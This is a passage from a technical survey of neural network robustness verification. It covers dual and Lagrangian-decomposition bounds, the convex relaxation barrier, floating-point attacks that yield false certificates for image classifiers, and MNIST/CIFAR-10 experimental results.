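- The input contributes $-(W_1^T\mu_2)^Ty_1$, whose minimum over the box is $-x_0^TW_1^T\mu_2-\varepsilon\|W_1^T\mu_2\|_1$.
- Each activation output contributes $a\,y$, where $a$ is its entry of $\lambda_i-W_i^T\mu_{i+1}$. The minimum is at the lower end of the range of $y$ if $a\ge 0$ and at the upper end otherwise.
- Each activation input contributes $\mu z-\lambda h(z)$, which the verifier minimizes over $l\le z\le u$.

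No variable appears in two of these terms, so the verifier can minimize each term separately and add the results to get the minimum of the sum. It solves many one-variable problems instead of one problem that couples every neuron.

For ReLU, the function $\mu z-\lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is linear on either side of zero, so its minimum is at an end of the interval or at the kink. For an unstable neuron this gives

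$$\min_{l\le z\le u}\big(\mu z-\lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\big)=\min\{\mu l,\;0,\;(\mu-\lambda)u\}.$$

A neuron that is always on contributes $\min\{(\mu-\lambda)l,(\mu-\lambda)u\}$, and one that is always off contributes $\min\{\mu l,\mu u\}$.

With a sigmoid $\sigma$, the minimum can also lie inside the interval, where the derivative $\mu-\lambda\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ vanishes. That requires $0<\mu/\lambda\le 1/4$, and then $\sigma(z)=\big(1\pm\sqrt{1-4\mu/\lambda}\big)/2$. The verifier compares any of these points inside the interval with the two endpoints. For an increasing activation $h$ without a closed form, it can cut the interval into pieces $[a,b]$ and compute $\min(\mu a,\mu b)+\min(-\lambda h(a),-\lambda h(b))$ on each. The smallest of these values never exceeds the true minimum and approaches it as the pieces shrink. Dvijotham and colleagues also mention brute-force discretization,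 but evaluating the function only at grid points can miss a minimum between them and give a bound that is too high.

### Why the dual suits a subgradient method

Call the sum of the minima $q(\mu,\lambda)$, and write $m$ for all the multipliers together and $v$ for all the variables. For a fixed $v$, the penalized objective $L(v,m)$ is an affine function of $m$ (linear plus a constant). For any $t$ between 0 and 1,

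$$L(v,tm+(1-t)m')=t\,L(v,m)+(1-t)\,L(v,m')\ge t\,q(m)+(1-t)\,q(m').$$

This holds for every $v$, so it holds for the minimum over $v$, and $q$ is concave. Maximizing $q$ is therefore a convex optimization problem, so every local maximum is a global maximum.

The multipliers are unconstrained. They can have either sign because they multiply equality constraints, and the inner minimum is always finite because every variable has a bounded range. Wong and Kolter's multipliers had to satisfy conditions that the backward pass met automatically, but this made the bound non-concave in the slopes, because the slopes of successive layers multiply each other.

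To improve the bound, the optimizer needs a direction. Let $y^*$ and $z^*$ be minimizers of the separate subproblems. The amounts by which they violate the equations,

$$z^*_{i+1}-W_iy^*_i-b_i\quad\text{and}\quad y^*_i-h_i(z^*_i),$$

form a vector $g$, and $L(v^*,m')=q(m)+g^T(m'-m)$. Since $q(m')$ is the minimum over all $v$, it is at most this value. That makes $g$ a supergradient, the counterpart of a gradient for a concave function with kinks. Supergradient ascent moves the multipliers a short distance along $g$ and repeats. Each step needs one multiplication by every weight matrix and one by its transpose, about as much as a forward and a backward pass through the network.

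In the running example neuron 2 is always on, so $x+1$ replaces its output and only neuron 1 needs multipliers. The dual function is

$$q(\mu,\lambda)=-1-\mu-|1+2\mu|+3\min(0,1+\lambda)+\min\{-\mu,\,0,\,3(\mu-\lambda)\}.$$

At $\mu=\lambda=0$ it equals $-2$, the interval arithmetic bound. The subproblems there give $x^*=1$ and $y^*=0$, while all values of $z$ tie, so we can take $z^*=3$. The linear equation holds, since $3-2-1=0$, and the violation of the activation equation is $0-3=-3$. A step of size $1/3$ gives $\lambda=-1$, and the bound is still $-2$. Now $x^*=1$ again, and ties allow $y^*=z^*=0$, so the linear equation has violation $-3$. A step of size $1/6$ gives $\mu=-1/2$ and

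$$q(-1/2,-1)=-1+\tfrac12-0+0+0=-\tfrac12,$$

the true minimum. With a second step twice as long, $\mu$ would be $-1$ and the bound $-1$, which is looser but still correct.

On the line $\lambda=-1$, with $\mu=-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the dual function is $\alpha-1-|2\alpha-1|$, which is the bound that backward propagation gives with lower slope $\alpha$. More generally, if $\lambda_i=W_i^T\mu_{i+1}$ in every hidden layer, the terms in $y_i$ vanish, and setting $\mu$ and $\lambda$ to Wong and Kolter's $\nu$ and $\hat\nu$ gives exactly their bound $J$. One backward pass with any slopes therefore gives a starting point for the ascent.

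### What the exact activations gain

For ReLU networks, the dual bounds are no tighter than the triangle relaxation's, because the dual is equivalent to the dual of the triangle linear program (Theorem 2 of the paper). A linear function has the same minimum over the ReLU graph as over the graph's convex hull, which is the triangle. The minimum of the one-variable subproblem is therefore the expression that Wong and Kolter's conjugate argument gave for the triangle, and the exact problem and the linear program have the same dual function $q$.

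The largest value of $q$ is the LP bound, as it is for other dual methods of this kind. These methods can still differ in how tight their bounds are before they converge, and Lagrangian decomposition later improved on this dual in that respect.

### Stopping at any time

*Anytime validity* means that an optimizer can stop after any iteration and still have a sound bound. Here it follows from weak duality, whose proof does not depend on how the multipliers were found. A bad step size or an error in the supergradient can loosen the bound but cannot make it false, as long as the verifier evaluates $q$ correctly. The bound can also fall from one iteration to the next, so the verifier keeps the best value so far and can stop as soon as that value proves the property. In the example, $\mu=-0.55$ and $\lambda=-1$ are enough to prove $f(x)>-0.6$, because they give a bound of $-0.55$.

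The example also shows how stopping early can lead to a false bound when a solver works on the linear program itself. Suppose it stops at $x=0$, $z_1=1$, $y_1=1$, which satisfies the relaxed constraints. The objective there is $y_1-(x+1)=0$. Treating 0 as a lower bound would imply $f(x)>-0.4$, which is false at $x=-1/2$. An early stop is safe if the solver also returns valid dual multipliers, because a valid bound can then be computed from them.

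Dvijotham and colleagues also used the validity of the bound at every step to tighten the pre-activation bounds. The verifier starts with bounds from interval arithmetic, then optimizes the dual for each hidden neuron for as long as the compute budget allows and keeps the new bound if it is tighter.

The guarantee holds only if the pre-activation bounds are correct, because weak duality requires the network's true values to lie within the assumed ranges. If the verifier wrongly used $l=1$ instead of $-1$ for neuron 1, so that $y$ and $z$ both ranged over $[1,3]$, then $\mu=\lambda=-1/2$ would give a supposed lower bound of 0, above the true minimum of $-1/2$. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, so floating-point rounding can invalidate the bound.

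### Rounding errors

In single precision (32-bit numbers), $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ evaluated from left to right is 0, because $2^{24}+1$ rounds to $2^{24}$. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) distinguishes two places where such rounding errors matter, the verifier's own computation and the execution of the network being verified.

An unconstrained dual makes the first problem easier. A rounded multiplier is still permitted, whereas rounding could break a constrained dual's equations. So the optimizer can run in ordinary arithmetic, and only the pre-activation bounds and the final evaluation of $q$ need downward rounding. The second problem remains, because even a perfectly computed bound applies to the real-number function $f$, not the program that runs.

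Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited such errors to produce false certificates from MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They darkened an image until MIPVerify only just certified it, used the verifier to find the worst input in the certified region, and added tiny random changes until the network's rounding errors flipped the label. The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five implementations of the same convolution.

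CROWN was harder to exploit because its bounds are looser. It verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones, so it issued no certificate for the attack to refute. Jia and Rinard then built a network for which CROWN did issue a false certificate. Loose bounds therefore give an honestly trained network some protection, but they don't protect against someone who chooses the weights.

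Later attacks gave similar results. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid neurons that compute sums like the one above in an MNIST network that Wong and Kolter had trained. The modified network had 98.11% accuracy in one precision and 0.11% in the other. All eight verifiers tested, including β-CROWN and DeepPoly, still certified images for the modified network. Murray studied certificates based on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change. For three normally trained networks, a search at the usual perturbation sizes found no test image whose certificate could be refuted through rounding. After Murray added large biases that cancel in exact arithmetic, the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates on MNIST and 7.9% on CIFAR-10.

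Several remedies exist, and each has a cost:

- A verifier can add the worst possible rounding error to every operation, as the tool ERAN does. Murray measured no loss for networks that run in 64-bit arithmetic. For 32-bit networks, even with lenient accounting, the share of CIFAR-10 images that ERAN's version of DeepPoly verified fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, though on MNIST it barely changed (97.09% to 96.73%). The accounting also has to match the order of operations in the deployed program, which Szász and colleagues point out is often unpredictable.
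- Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks, whose weights and activations are multiples of fixed steps, so that rounding the output removes the error completely.
- Software verifiers can analyse the network's code directly, as in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), but they do not scale to large networks.
- A proof assistant can recheck a certificate from an untrusted optimizer. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, do this in Lean for α-CROWN and β-CROWN certificates, replaying the bounds step by step. On 30 MNIST properties, Lean's own bound propagation proved 6, while an α-CROWN run outside Lean reported 13 that still needed replaying. The Lean run used fast built-in floating-point numbers, which Lean's logic cannot reason about, so even these proofs rest on an assumption about rounding.

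The problem is still open in practice. Murray lists α,β-CROWN and Marabou among the current verifiers that assume real arithmetic throughout.

### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Dvijotham and colleagues bounded the worst-case error rate from above with their dual and from below with a gradient-based attack. They allowed up to 300 seconds for each pair of test image and rival label. They concentrated on tanh and sigmoid networks because Theorem 2 already establishes the best bound the method can reach on ReLU networks.

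The two bounds nearly met for perturbations of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. The comparison method, a semidefinite relaxation that handles only one hidden layer, gave a useful bound only on the smallest network, with 20 hidden units. On networks trained on attacked images, the dual gave what the paper describes as the first non-trivial verified bounds for CIFAR-10, though the classifiers were rather poor. The paper presents its results mostly as curves, which make the trend easier to see than the size of the gaps. Wong and Kolter had stronger results for larger perturbations, but on networks trained to make their bound tight.

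### Learning to predict the multipliers

Running an optimizer for every image would make training on this dual very slow. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) instead trained a second network to output the multipliers. It takes the classifier's activations and the correct label as input. They trained both networks together on a loss that combines classification error with the dual bound. This works only because any multipliers give a valid bound, so an inaccurate prediction loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. If the multipliers had to satisfy exact equations or be exactly optimal, a network's approximate output could hardly meet that requirement.

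The classifiers had the same general design as Wong and Kolter's. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Data set | $\varepsilon$ | Training method | Clean error | Error under PGD | Certified error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | predicted multipliers | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Wong and Kolter | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |
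| SVHN | 0.01 | predicted multipliers | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | predicted multipliers | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |

On MNIST, training matched Wong and Kolter's result in 6 minutes and reached its best result in 20 minutes, compared with their five hours on a slightly slower graphics processor.

Much of the MNIST gain came from training the classifier to suit the loose bound, rather than from the multipliers. A control version that always output zeros, which reduces the dual to interval arithmetic, already had a certified error of 5.00%, compared with 4.44% for the best learned version. On CIFAR-10 the errors were 72.21% and 70.79%. Because each version trained its own classifier, these differences reflect the quality of both the multipliers and the classifier.

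The comparison is cleaner on SVHN, where the best network appears to be the same one in two sets of results, since its clean and attack errors match across them. The predicted multipliers alone certified an error of at most 41.52%, and a full verification run lowered that bound to 37.56%.

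## 2019: one optimum for primal and dual methods, and what reaching it gained

By the end of 2018, there were two kinds of relaxation-based verifiers. Primal methods such as CROWN bound each activation above and below with linear functions, and dual methods such as Wong and Kolter's choose multipliers. Salman and colleagues proved that both kinds have the same best possible result, then measured how much a verifier gains by reaching it.

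### A common form for the relaxations

Their framework replaces each activation equation $y=h(z)$ by

$$\underline h(z)\le y\le\overline h(z),\qquad l\le z\le u,$$

where $\underline h$ is a convex function below $h$ and $\overline h$ is a concave function above it. CROWN, DeepPoly, Fast-Lin and Wong and Kolter's method all use one straight line for each. The tightest choice is the greatest convex function below $h$ and the smallest concave function above it, which together bound the convex hull of the graph. For ReLU that is the triangle, so for ReLU networks the best result in the framework is the LP bound. For tanh, the hull's boundary consists of straight segments and pieces of the tanh curve.

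Semidefinite relaxations, which rewrite ReLU as a quadratic constraint, fall outside the framework. They are sometimes tighter than the LP bound and sometimes looser.

### Strong duality for the relaxed problem

If $\underline h$ and $\overline h$ have bounded slope between $l$ and $u$, the Lagrangian dual bound with the best multipliers equals the optimum of the relaxed problem (Theorem 4.1). In general, a Lagrangian dual bound can be looser than the optimum of the problem it comes from.

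For ReLU networks, the equality of the primal and dual optima is a standard result because the relaxed problem is a linear program. For curved relaxations, the standard proof needs Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly. Verification problems can lack such a point. Suppose a neuron's input $z$ is always $-1$, but the verifier knows only that it lies in $[-1,1]$. The upper and lower edges of the triangle relaxation meet at $z=-1$, so the output $y$ must be 0 and cannot satisfy both bounds strictly. A split constraint can have the same effect by forcing an earlier neuron into a corner of its triangle.

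The proof avoids Slater's condition by working out how the optimum responds to small errors in the constraints. Let $v(s)$ be the minimum when the constraints may be off by the amounts in a vector $s$, so that $v(0)$ is the relaxed optimum. An error in one layer grows by at most a fixed factor in each later layer, since the weights are fixed and the bounding functions have bounded slope. There is therefore a constant $C$ with

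$$v(s)\ge v(0)-C\|s\|.$$

The function $v$ is also convex, because the relaxed problem is. A convex function that falls no faster than this has a supporting plane of finite slope at $s=0$, so some vector $m$ of multipliers satisfies $v(s)+m^Ts\ge v(0)$ for every $s$. With these multipliers, the minimum of the penalized objective is at least $v(0)$. By weak duality it is also at most $v(0)$, so the two are equal.

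### The same value for the dual of the exact problem

The dual of the exact problem gives the same best bound as the dual of the tightest relaxation (Theorem 4.2), even though the exact minimum is usually higher than the relaxed one. Dvijotham and colleagues had proved this for ReLU. The new theorem covers any nonlinear layer in which no two outputs share an input, including sigmoid, tanh and ReLU layers, and max pooling if its windows do not overlap.

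The proof compares the two dual functions neuron by neuron. In the exact dual, a neuron contributes the minimum of $\mu z-\lambda h(z)$ over $l\le z\le u$. As with ReLU, one can replace the graph of $h$ by its convex hull without changing this minimum. When $\lambda$ is positive, the minimum over the hull takes $y$ as large as possible, which is $\overline h(z)$. When $\lambda$ is negative, it takes $\underline h(z)$. So

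$$\min_{l\le z\le u}\big(\mu z-\lambda h(z)\big)=\min_{l\le z\le u}\begin{cases}\mu z-\lambda\,\overline h(z) & \lambda\ge 0\\ \mu z-\lambda\,\underline h(z) & \lambda<0.\end{cases}$$

The relaxed dual has two multipliers per neuron, one for each bounding function. Subtracting the same amount from both until one reaches zero never lowers the bound, because $\overline h$ is nowhere below $\underline h$. A single signed $\lambda$ is therefore enough, and the two dual functions are identical. Wong and Kolter made a similar simplification that could fail at the corners of the triangle, but this one cannot, because $\mu$ remains free and $z$ keeps its range.

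The primal and dual methods have the same optimum, so the choice between them depends on computation. For curved activations, Salman and colleagues recommend the dual of the exact problem, partly because the constraints of the relaxed problem may have no simple formula.

### What is left for an optimizer to gain

For given pre-activation bounds, let $b_0$ be the bound from some fixed choice of slopes or multipliers. Any optimizer that adjusts them produces values $b$ with

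$$b\le p_{\mathrm{LP}}\le p^*,$$

where $p_{\mathrm{LP}}$ is the LP bound and $p^*$ the true minimum. It can recover the distance from $b_0$ to $p_{\mathrm{LP}}$ and nothing of the distance from $p_{\mathrm{LP}}$ to $p^*$.

In the running example on $[-1,1]$ the second distance is zero. On the wider region $[-2,1]$ it is not. Now $z_1$ lies in $[-3,3]$ and $z_2$ in $[-1,2]$, so both neurons are unstable, while the true minimum is still $-1/2$. The output of neuron 2 has a negative sign, so the linear program raises it to the top edge of its triangle, $2(x+2)/3$. The program's optimum is $-1$, at $x=-1/2$. Backward propagation with lower slope $\alpha$ on neuron 1 gives

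$$-1-|3\alpha-1|.$$

The area rule picks $\alpha=0$ and gives a bound of $-2$, Wong and Kolter's choice of $\alpha=1/2$ gives $-3/2$, and the best slope, $\alpha=1/3$, gives $-1$. An optimizer that starts from the area rule can therefore raise the bound by 1, but it cannot close the remaining gap of $1/2$.

### The experiment

To find out how large these two distances are in practice, Salman and colleagues compared three bounds on ReLU networks:

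- The *full LP* uses the tightest pre-activation bounds that the triangles allow and solves the program for each rival label exactly.
- The *final LP* takes its pre-activation bounds from Wong and Kolter's method and solves only the programs for the rival labels exactly.
- The *Wong–Kolter bound* uses fixed slopes throughout.

An optimizer that also tightens the pre-activation bounds can give a tighter bound than the final LP's, but not one tighter than the full LP's, because the LP relaxation limits each pre-activation bound too.

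The study used the PGD attack and a mixed-integer solver to gauge the networks' true robustness. The solver treats each neuron's on/off state as a binary variable and gives exact answers if it finishes within an hour. The networks were convolutional or fully connected, the latter with one, two or nine hidden layers. Some were trained normally, some on images attacked by PGD, and some using the Wong–Kolter bound. At about ten seconds per linear program, a network with 10,000 neurons would take one machine around eleven days for ten images. The whole study solved roughly 100 million programs, which took 22 CPU-years.

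The first comparison was of worst-case error on the MNIST test set, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. A range for the exact solver means that it ran out of time on some images.

| Training | $\varepsilon$ | Error under PGD | Exact solver | Full LP | Wong–Kolter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| normal | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
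| on attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| on the bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| on the bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the normally trained network at $\varepsilon=0.02$, the full LP certifies 8.7 percentage points more images than the Wong–Kolter bound. But the true error is at most 13.48%, so at least 12.9 points of the LP's 26.41% error bound come from the relaxation itself, and no choice of slopes or multipliers can remove them.

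The results differ for networks trained on the bound. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, the full LP closes 95% of the gap between the Wong–Kolter bound and the exact answer, but the network misclassifies 39% of unperturbed images, so the tighter bound is of limited use. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the network is much more accurate, and the full LP closes 28% of a gap of less than four points.

The second comparison was of the minimum distortion, the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which a harmful input exists. PGD gives an upper bound on it, and each of the three verification methods gives a lower bound by searching over $\varepsilon$. The values below are averages over ten images, in thousandths.

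| Network | Training | Wong–Kolter bound | Final LP | Full LP | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two convolutional layers | normal | 14.98 | 16.29 | 18.87 | 52.70 |
| MNIST, four convolutional layers | normal | 6.12 | 6.42 | 8.76 | 43.32 |
| MNIST, nine hidden layers of 500 | on attacked images | 20.77 | 21.99 | 28.50 | 129.45 |
| MNIST, two convolutional layers | on the bound | 153.17 | 160.83 | 160.83 | 226.72 |
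| CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers | normal | 7.48 | 7.86 | 8.46 | 20.13 |

Salman and colleagues report that on MNIST, PGD's value was 1.5 to 5 times the lower bounds for networks trained normally or on attacked images, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained on the bound. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was 1.5 to 2. These ranges are approximate. For the network with four convolutional layers, for instance, the ratio of the averages is 4.9 for the full LP but 7.1 for the Wong–Kolter bound.

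The middle columns separate the gain due to the final LP from the gain due to better pre-activation bounds. In the first row, the final LP accounts for a third of the total gain and the better bounds for two thirds. In the second row, the better bounds account for almost nine tenths. For these networks, optimizing only the final LP would have gained little.

These numbers come from a small sample of ten images, and PGD's value can exceed the true minimum distortion, which would make the gap look larger than it is. The search for the two LP methods stopped at a resolution of 5% of the Wong–Kolter value. The gain measured in the fourth row is exactly 5%, one step of that search, so the true gain may be somewhat larger.

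The paper concludes that there is a "convex relaxation barrier", which better solvers cannot overcome. It adds that the barrier need not matter for training. Networks trained with interval arithmetic had some of the best certified accuracies at the time, even though its bounds are loose.

### Outside the conditions of the experiment

The experiment bounded each problem as a whole, without splitting it into cases, and used only the triangle inequalities. Later methods dropped both restrictions.

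The triangle relates a neuron's output only to $z$, a weighted sum of many inputs, but a relaxation can instead relate the output to each input. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, derived the tightest relaxation of this kind for inputs in a box. On a fully connected MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons, at $\varepsilon=0.026$, the triangle LP verified 201 images and took 50.5 seconds per image. A propagation method that swaps in the new inequalities as upper lines verified 279 images and took 8.7 seconds per image. It beat the triangle LP on six of seven networks, all but one trained for robustness.

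Adding the inequalities to the linear program instead raised the number of images verified on the first network to 429 and took 136.7 seconds per image. An attack found no adversarial example for 842 images, so even the tighter program verified only about half of the images that might be provable. Roth's *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) explains how k-ReLU, one of the methods that relax several neurons together, recovers correlations within a layer that the triangle relaxation discards.

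Extra constraints raise the limit but cannot remove it for every network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove this in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, even for a relaxation that takes the exact convex hull of each layer. In their example, the first layer's outputs $(u_1,u_2)$ can reach $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ but not the midpoint $(1,1)$. The rest of the network computes $|u_1-1|+|u_2-1|$, which is at least 1 at every reachable point but 0 at $(1,1)$. A convex set that contains both end points also contains the midpoint, so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0. The error can be made arbitrarily large, and the result extends to relaxations that jointly handle any fixed fraction of the layers below one.

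Branching avoids this obstacle because each case can have its own convex set. The limit from the two theorems still applies within each case, but a split can only raise it. In the running example on $[-2,1]$, the verifier can split neuron 2. If $z_2\le 0$, the neuron's output is 0 and $f(x)\ge 0$. If $z_2\ge 0$, then $x\ge -1$, which leaves the original problem on $[-1,1]$, whose LP bound is the true minimum $-1/2$. The fixed area rule still gives only $-1$ there, the same as the LP bound before the split, so the verifier has to optimize the slope to get $-1/2$.

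## 2020–2021: Lagrangian decomposition and first-order solvers on GPUs

None of the methods so far can give a tighter bound than the LP, so the question after 2019 was how quickly a verifier could get close to the LP bound. Speed matters most in branch and bound, where a hard property can require bounds for many thousands of subproblems. In 2020, *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, by researchers at Oxford and DeepMind, proposed a dual problem with half as many multipliers as that of Dvijotham and colleagues, along with two solvers that run on a graphics processor (GPU). De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) then built a complete verifier around this method in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*.

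### Two copies of every pre-activation

The notation is the same as before, and unstable neurons have the triangle relaxation.

Each hidden vector $z_i$ appears in two places, the linear layer that computes it and the activation that uses it. The decomposition gives each place its own copy, $z_{A,i}$ for the linear layer and $z_{B,i}$ for the activation, and requires $z_{A,i}=z_{B,i}$. The problem is still the same linear program, but apart from these equations its constraints now fall into groups that share no variables:

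- The input group contains $y_1\in X$ and $z_{A,2}=W_1y_1+b_1$.
- The group for hidden layer $i$ contains the relaxed activation, which links $z_{B,i}$ to $y_i$, and the linear layer after it, $z_{A,i+1}=W_iy_i+b_i$.

A vector of multipliers $\rho_i$ now prices the disagreement between the two copies at each hidden layer:

$$q(\rho)=\min\; c^Tz_{A,k}+\sum_{i=2}^{k-1}\rho_i^T(z_{B,i}-z_{A,i}).$$

The minimum is over all variables, subject to the constraints inside each group. As before, the multipliers can have either sign, and every $\rho$ gives a valid lower bound. Guignard and Kim described this technique, also known as variable splitting, in 1987.

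### The subproblems in closed form

Because the groups share no variables, the verifier can minimize over each one separately. Set $\rho_k=-c$, so that the objective fits the same pattern as the other terms. The input group then contributes

$$-\rho_2^T(W_1x_0+b_1)-\varepsilon\|W_1^T\rho_2\|_1 .$$

For hidden layer $i$, substitute the linear layer into the objective and write $\kappa_i=W_i^T\rho_{i+1}$. The group contributes the constant $-\rho_{i+1}^Tb_i$ plus, for each neuron, the minimum of $\rho z-\kappa y$ over the permitted pairs $(z,y)$. For an unstable neuron, those pairs form the triangle, and the minimum is

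$$\min\{\rho l,\;0,\;(\rho-\kappa)u\}.$$

This is the expression from the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues, with $\rho$ and $\kappa$ in place of $\mu$ and $\lambda$. Their formulas for stable neurons also apply here with the same substitution.

In the running example there is only one hidden layer, so $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ denote the multipliers of its two neurons. The output weights $(1,-1)$ give $\kappa=(-1,1)$, and

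$$q(\rho)=-\rho_1-\rho_2-|2\rho_1+\rho_2|+\min(-\rho_1,\,0,\,3+3\rho_1)+2\min(0,\,\rho_2-1).$$

The first three terms come from the input, the fourth from neuron 1 and the last from neuron 2. At $\rho=(0,0)$ the bound is $-2$, which interval arithmetic also gives. At $\rho=(-1/2,1)$ it is $-1/2$, the true minimum.

### The same optimum with fewer multipliers

Dvijotham and colleagues used two multipliers per hidden neuron, $\mu$ for the linear equation and $\lambda$ for the activation. Lagrangian decomposition uses only one, $\rho$, which corresponds to $\mu$. For any $\mu$ and $\lambda$, setting $\rho=\mu$ gives a bound at least as tight as the bound from Dvijotham and colleagues (Theorem 2 in De Palma and colleagues).

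The proof compares the two duals one neuron at a time. As before, minimizing $\mu z-\kappa y$ over the triangle gives the same value as minimizing it over the ReLU graph. Adding and subtracting $\lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ changes nothing, and a minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the separate minima:

$$\min_{l\le z\le u}\big(\mu z-\kappa\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\big)\;\ge\;\min_{l\le z\le u}\big(\mu z-\lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\big)+\min_{\mathrm{ReLU}(l)\le y\le \mathrm{ReLU}(u)}(\lambda-\kappa)\,y .$$

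The left side is the neuron's term in the decomposition, and the right side is the sum of its two terms in the earlier dual. If $\lambda=\kappa$, the last term vanishes and the two sides are equal. So the decomposition is the earlier dual with $\lambda$ fixed at $W_i^T\rho_{i+1}$, and for any given $\mu$ no other $\lambda$ gives a better bound. The restricted space therefore contains an optimum, and the best bound from either dual is the LP bound. The theorem covers ReLU networks, but the argument also works for any increasing activation function if the hull of its graph replaces the triangle.

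In the example, a poor choice of $\lambda$ loosens the bound. At $\mu=-1/2$ and $\lambda=0$, the earlier dual gives $-2$, while the decomposition, which has no $\lambda$, gives $-1/2$ at the same $\mu$.

Salman and colleagues had written down the restricted dual in an appendix, but had not examined whether it helps an iterative solver. The theorem does not show whether it does, because it compares bounds at the same $\mu$, and two solvers given the same time will not reach the same $\mu$. Iterations on the decomposition also take longer. In one of the experiments below, supergradient ascent on the decomposition completed 160 iterations in about the time that the solver for the earlier dual completed 260.

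### Supergradient ascent

The simpler of the two solvers works like that of Dvijotham and colleagues:

1. Choose a starting $\rho$.
2. Solve every subproblem in closed form and record the minimizers $z_A^*$ and $z_B^*$.
3. Replace $\rho$ by $\rho+s\,(z_B^*-z_A^*)$, where $s$ is the step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for as long as time allows, then return $q(\rho)$.

The difference between the copies, $z_B - z_A$, is a supergradient, so each update raises the Lagrange multiplier wherever $z_B > z_A$ and lowers it wherever $z_B < z_A$. In practice, the solver uses Adam, which adapts the step for each coordinate, with a step size that shrinks over the run.

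The example starts at $\rho=(0,0)$, where every $x$ ties. Choosing $x=0$ gives $z_A=(1,1)$. Neuron 1 has a tie between $z=-1$ and $z=0$, and neuron 2 has its minimum at $z=2$, so we can choose $z_B=(0,2)$. The supergradient is $(-1,1)$, and a step of size 1 gives $\rho=(-1,1)$ with bound $-1$. There the minimizer is $x=-1$, so $z_A=(-1,0)$, and ties allow $z_B=(0,0)$. The supergradient is $(1,0)$, and a step of size $1/2$ gives $\rho=(-1/2,1)$ with bound $-1/2$. A second step of size 1 would overshoot to $\rho=(0,1)$, and the bound would fall back to $-2$.

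### The proximal method

The second solver makes such overshooting less likely. Each outer iteration looks for a new $\rho'$ that maximizes

$$q(\rho')-\sum_i\frac{\eta_i}{2}\|\rho'_i-\rho_i\|^2 ,$$

where the squared term keeps $\rho'$ near the current $\rho$. A large weight $\eta_i$ makes this problem easier to solve but allows only small moves. By duality, the solver can instead minimize the augmented Lagrangian,

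$$c^Tz_{A,k}+\sum_{i=2}^{k-1}\Big(\rho_i^T(z_{B,i}-z_{A,i})+\frac{1}{2\eta_i}\|z_{B,i}-z_{A,i}\|^2\Big),$$

over the same groups of constraints, and then update $\rho_i$ by $(z_{B,i}-z_{A,i})/\eta_i$.

The squared terms connect neighbouring groups, so this minimum has no closed form. De Palma and colleagues approximate it with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which replaces the objective with its linear approximation at the current point, minimizes that, and moves part of the way towards the result. The linear problem is the one with the closed-form solution above, except that

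$$g_i=\rho_i+\frac{z_{B,i}-z_{A,i}}{\eta_i}$$

takes the place of $\rho_i$. The new point is an average of two points that satisfy the group's constraints, so it satisfies them as well.

The full method is:

1. Choose a starting $\rho$ and set all the copies to the minimizers of $q(\rho)$.
2. Go through the groups from the input to the output. For each, compute the Frank–Wolfe target $(\hat z_{B,i},\hat z_{A,i+1})$ and move the current copies a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards it.
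3. Repeat step 2 a fixed number of times. The experiments used two passes.
4. Add $(z_{B,i}-z_{A,i})/\eta_i$ to each $\rho_i$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then compute $q(\rho)$ exactly from the closed forms and return it.

Along the line to the target, the augmented Lagrangian is a quadratic function of $\gamma$, so the best step has a formula. With $d_B=\hat z_{B,i}-z_{B,i}$ and $d_A=\hat z_{A,i+1}-z_{A,i+1}$, it is

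$$\gamma=\frac{g_{i+1}^Td_A-g_i^Td_B}{\|d_B\|^2/\eta_i+\|d_A\|^2/\eta_{i+1}},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. For the last group, $g_k=-c$ and the term with $\eta_k$ disappears, and the input group has no $B$ terms. Nobody has to tune these inner steps, but someone still has to choose the weights $\eta_i$. Step 5 is essential for soundness, because two passes leave the augmented Lagrangian above its minimum and its value may be too high to serve as a bound.

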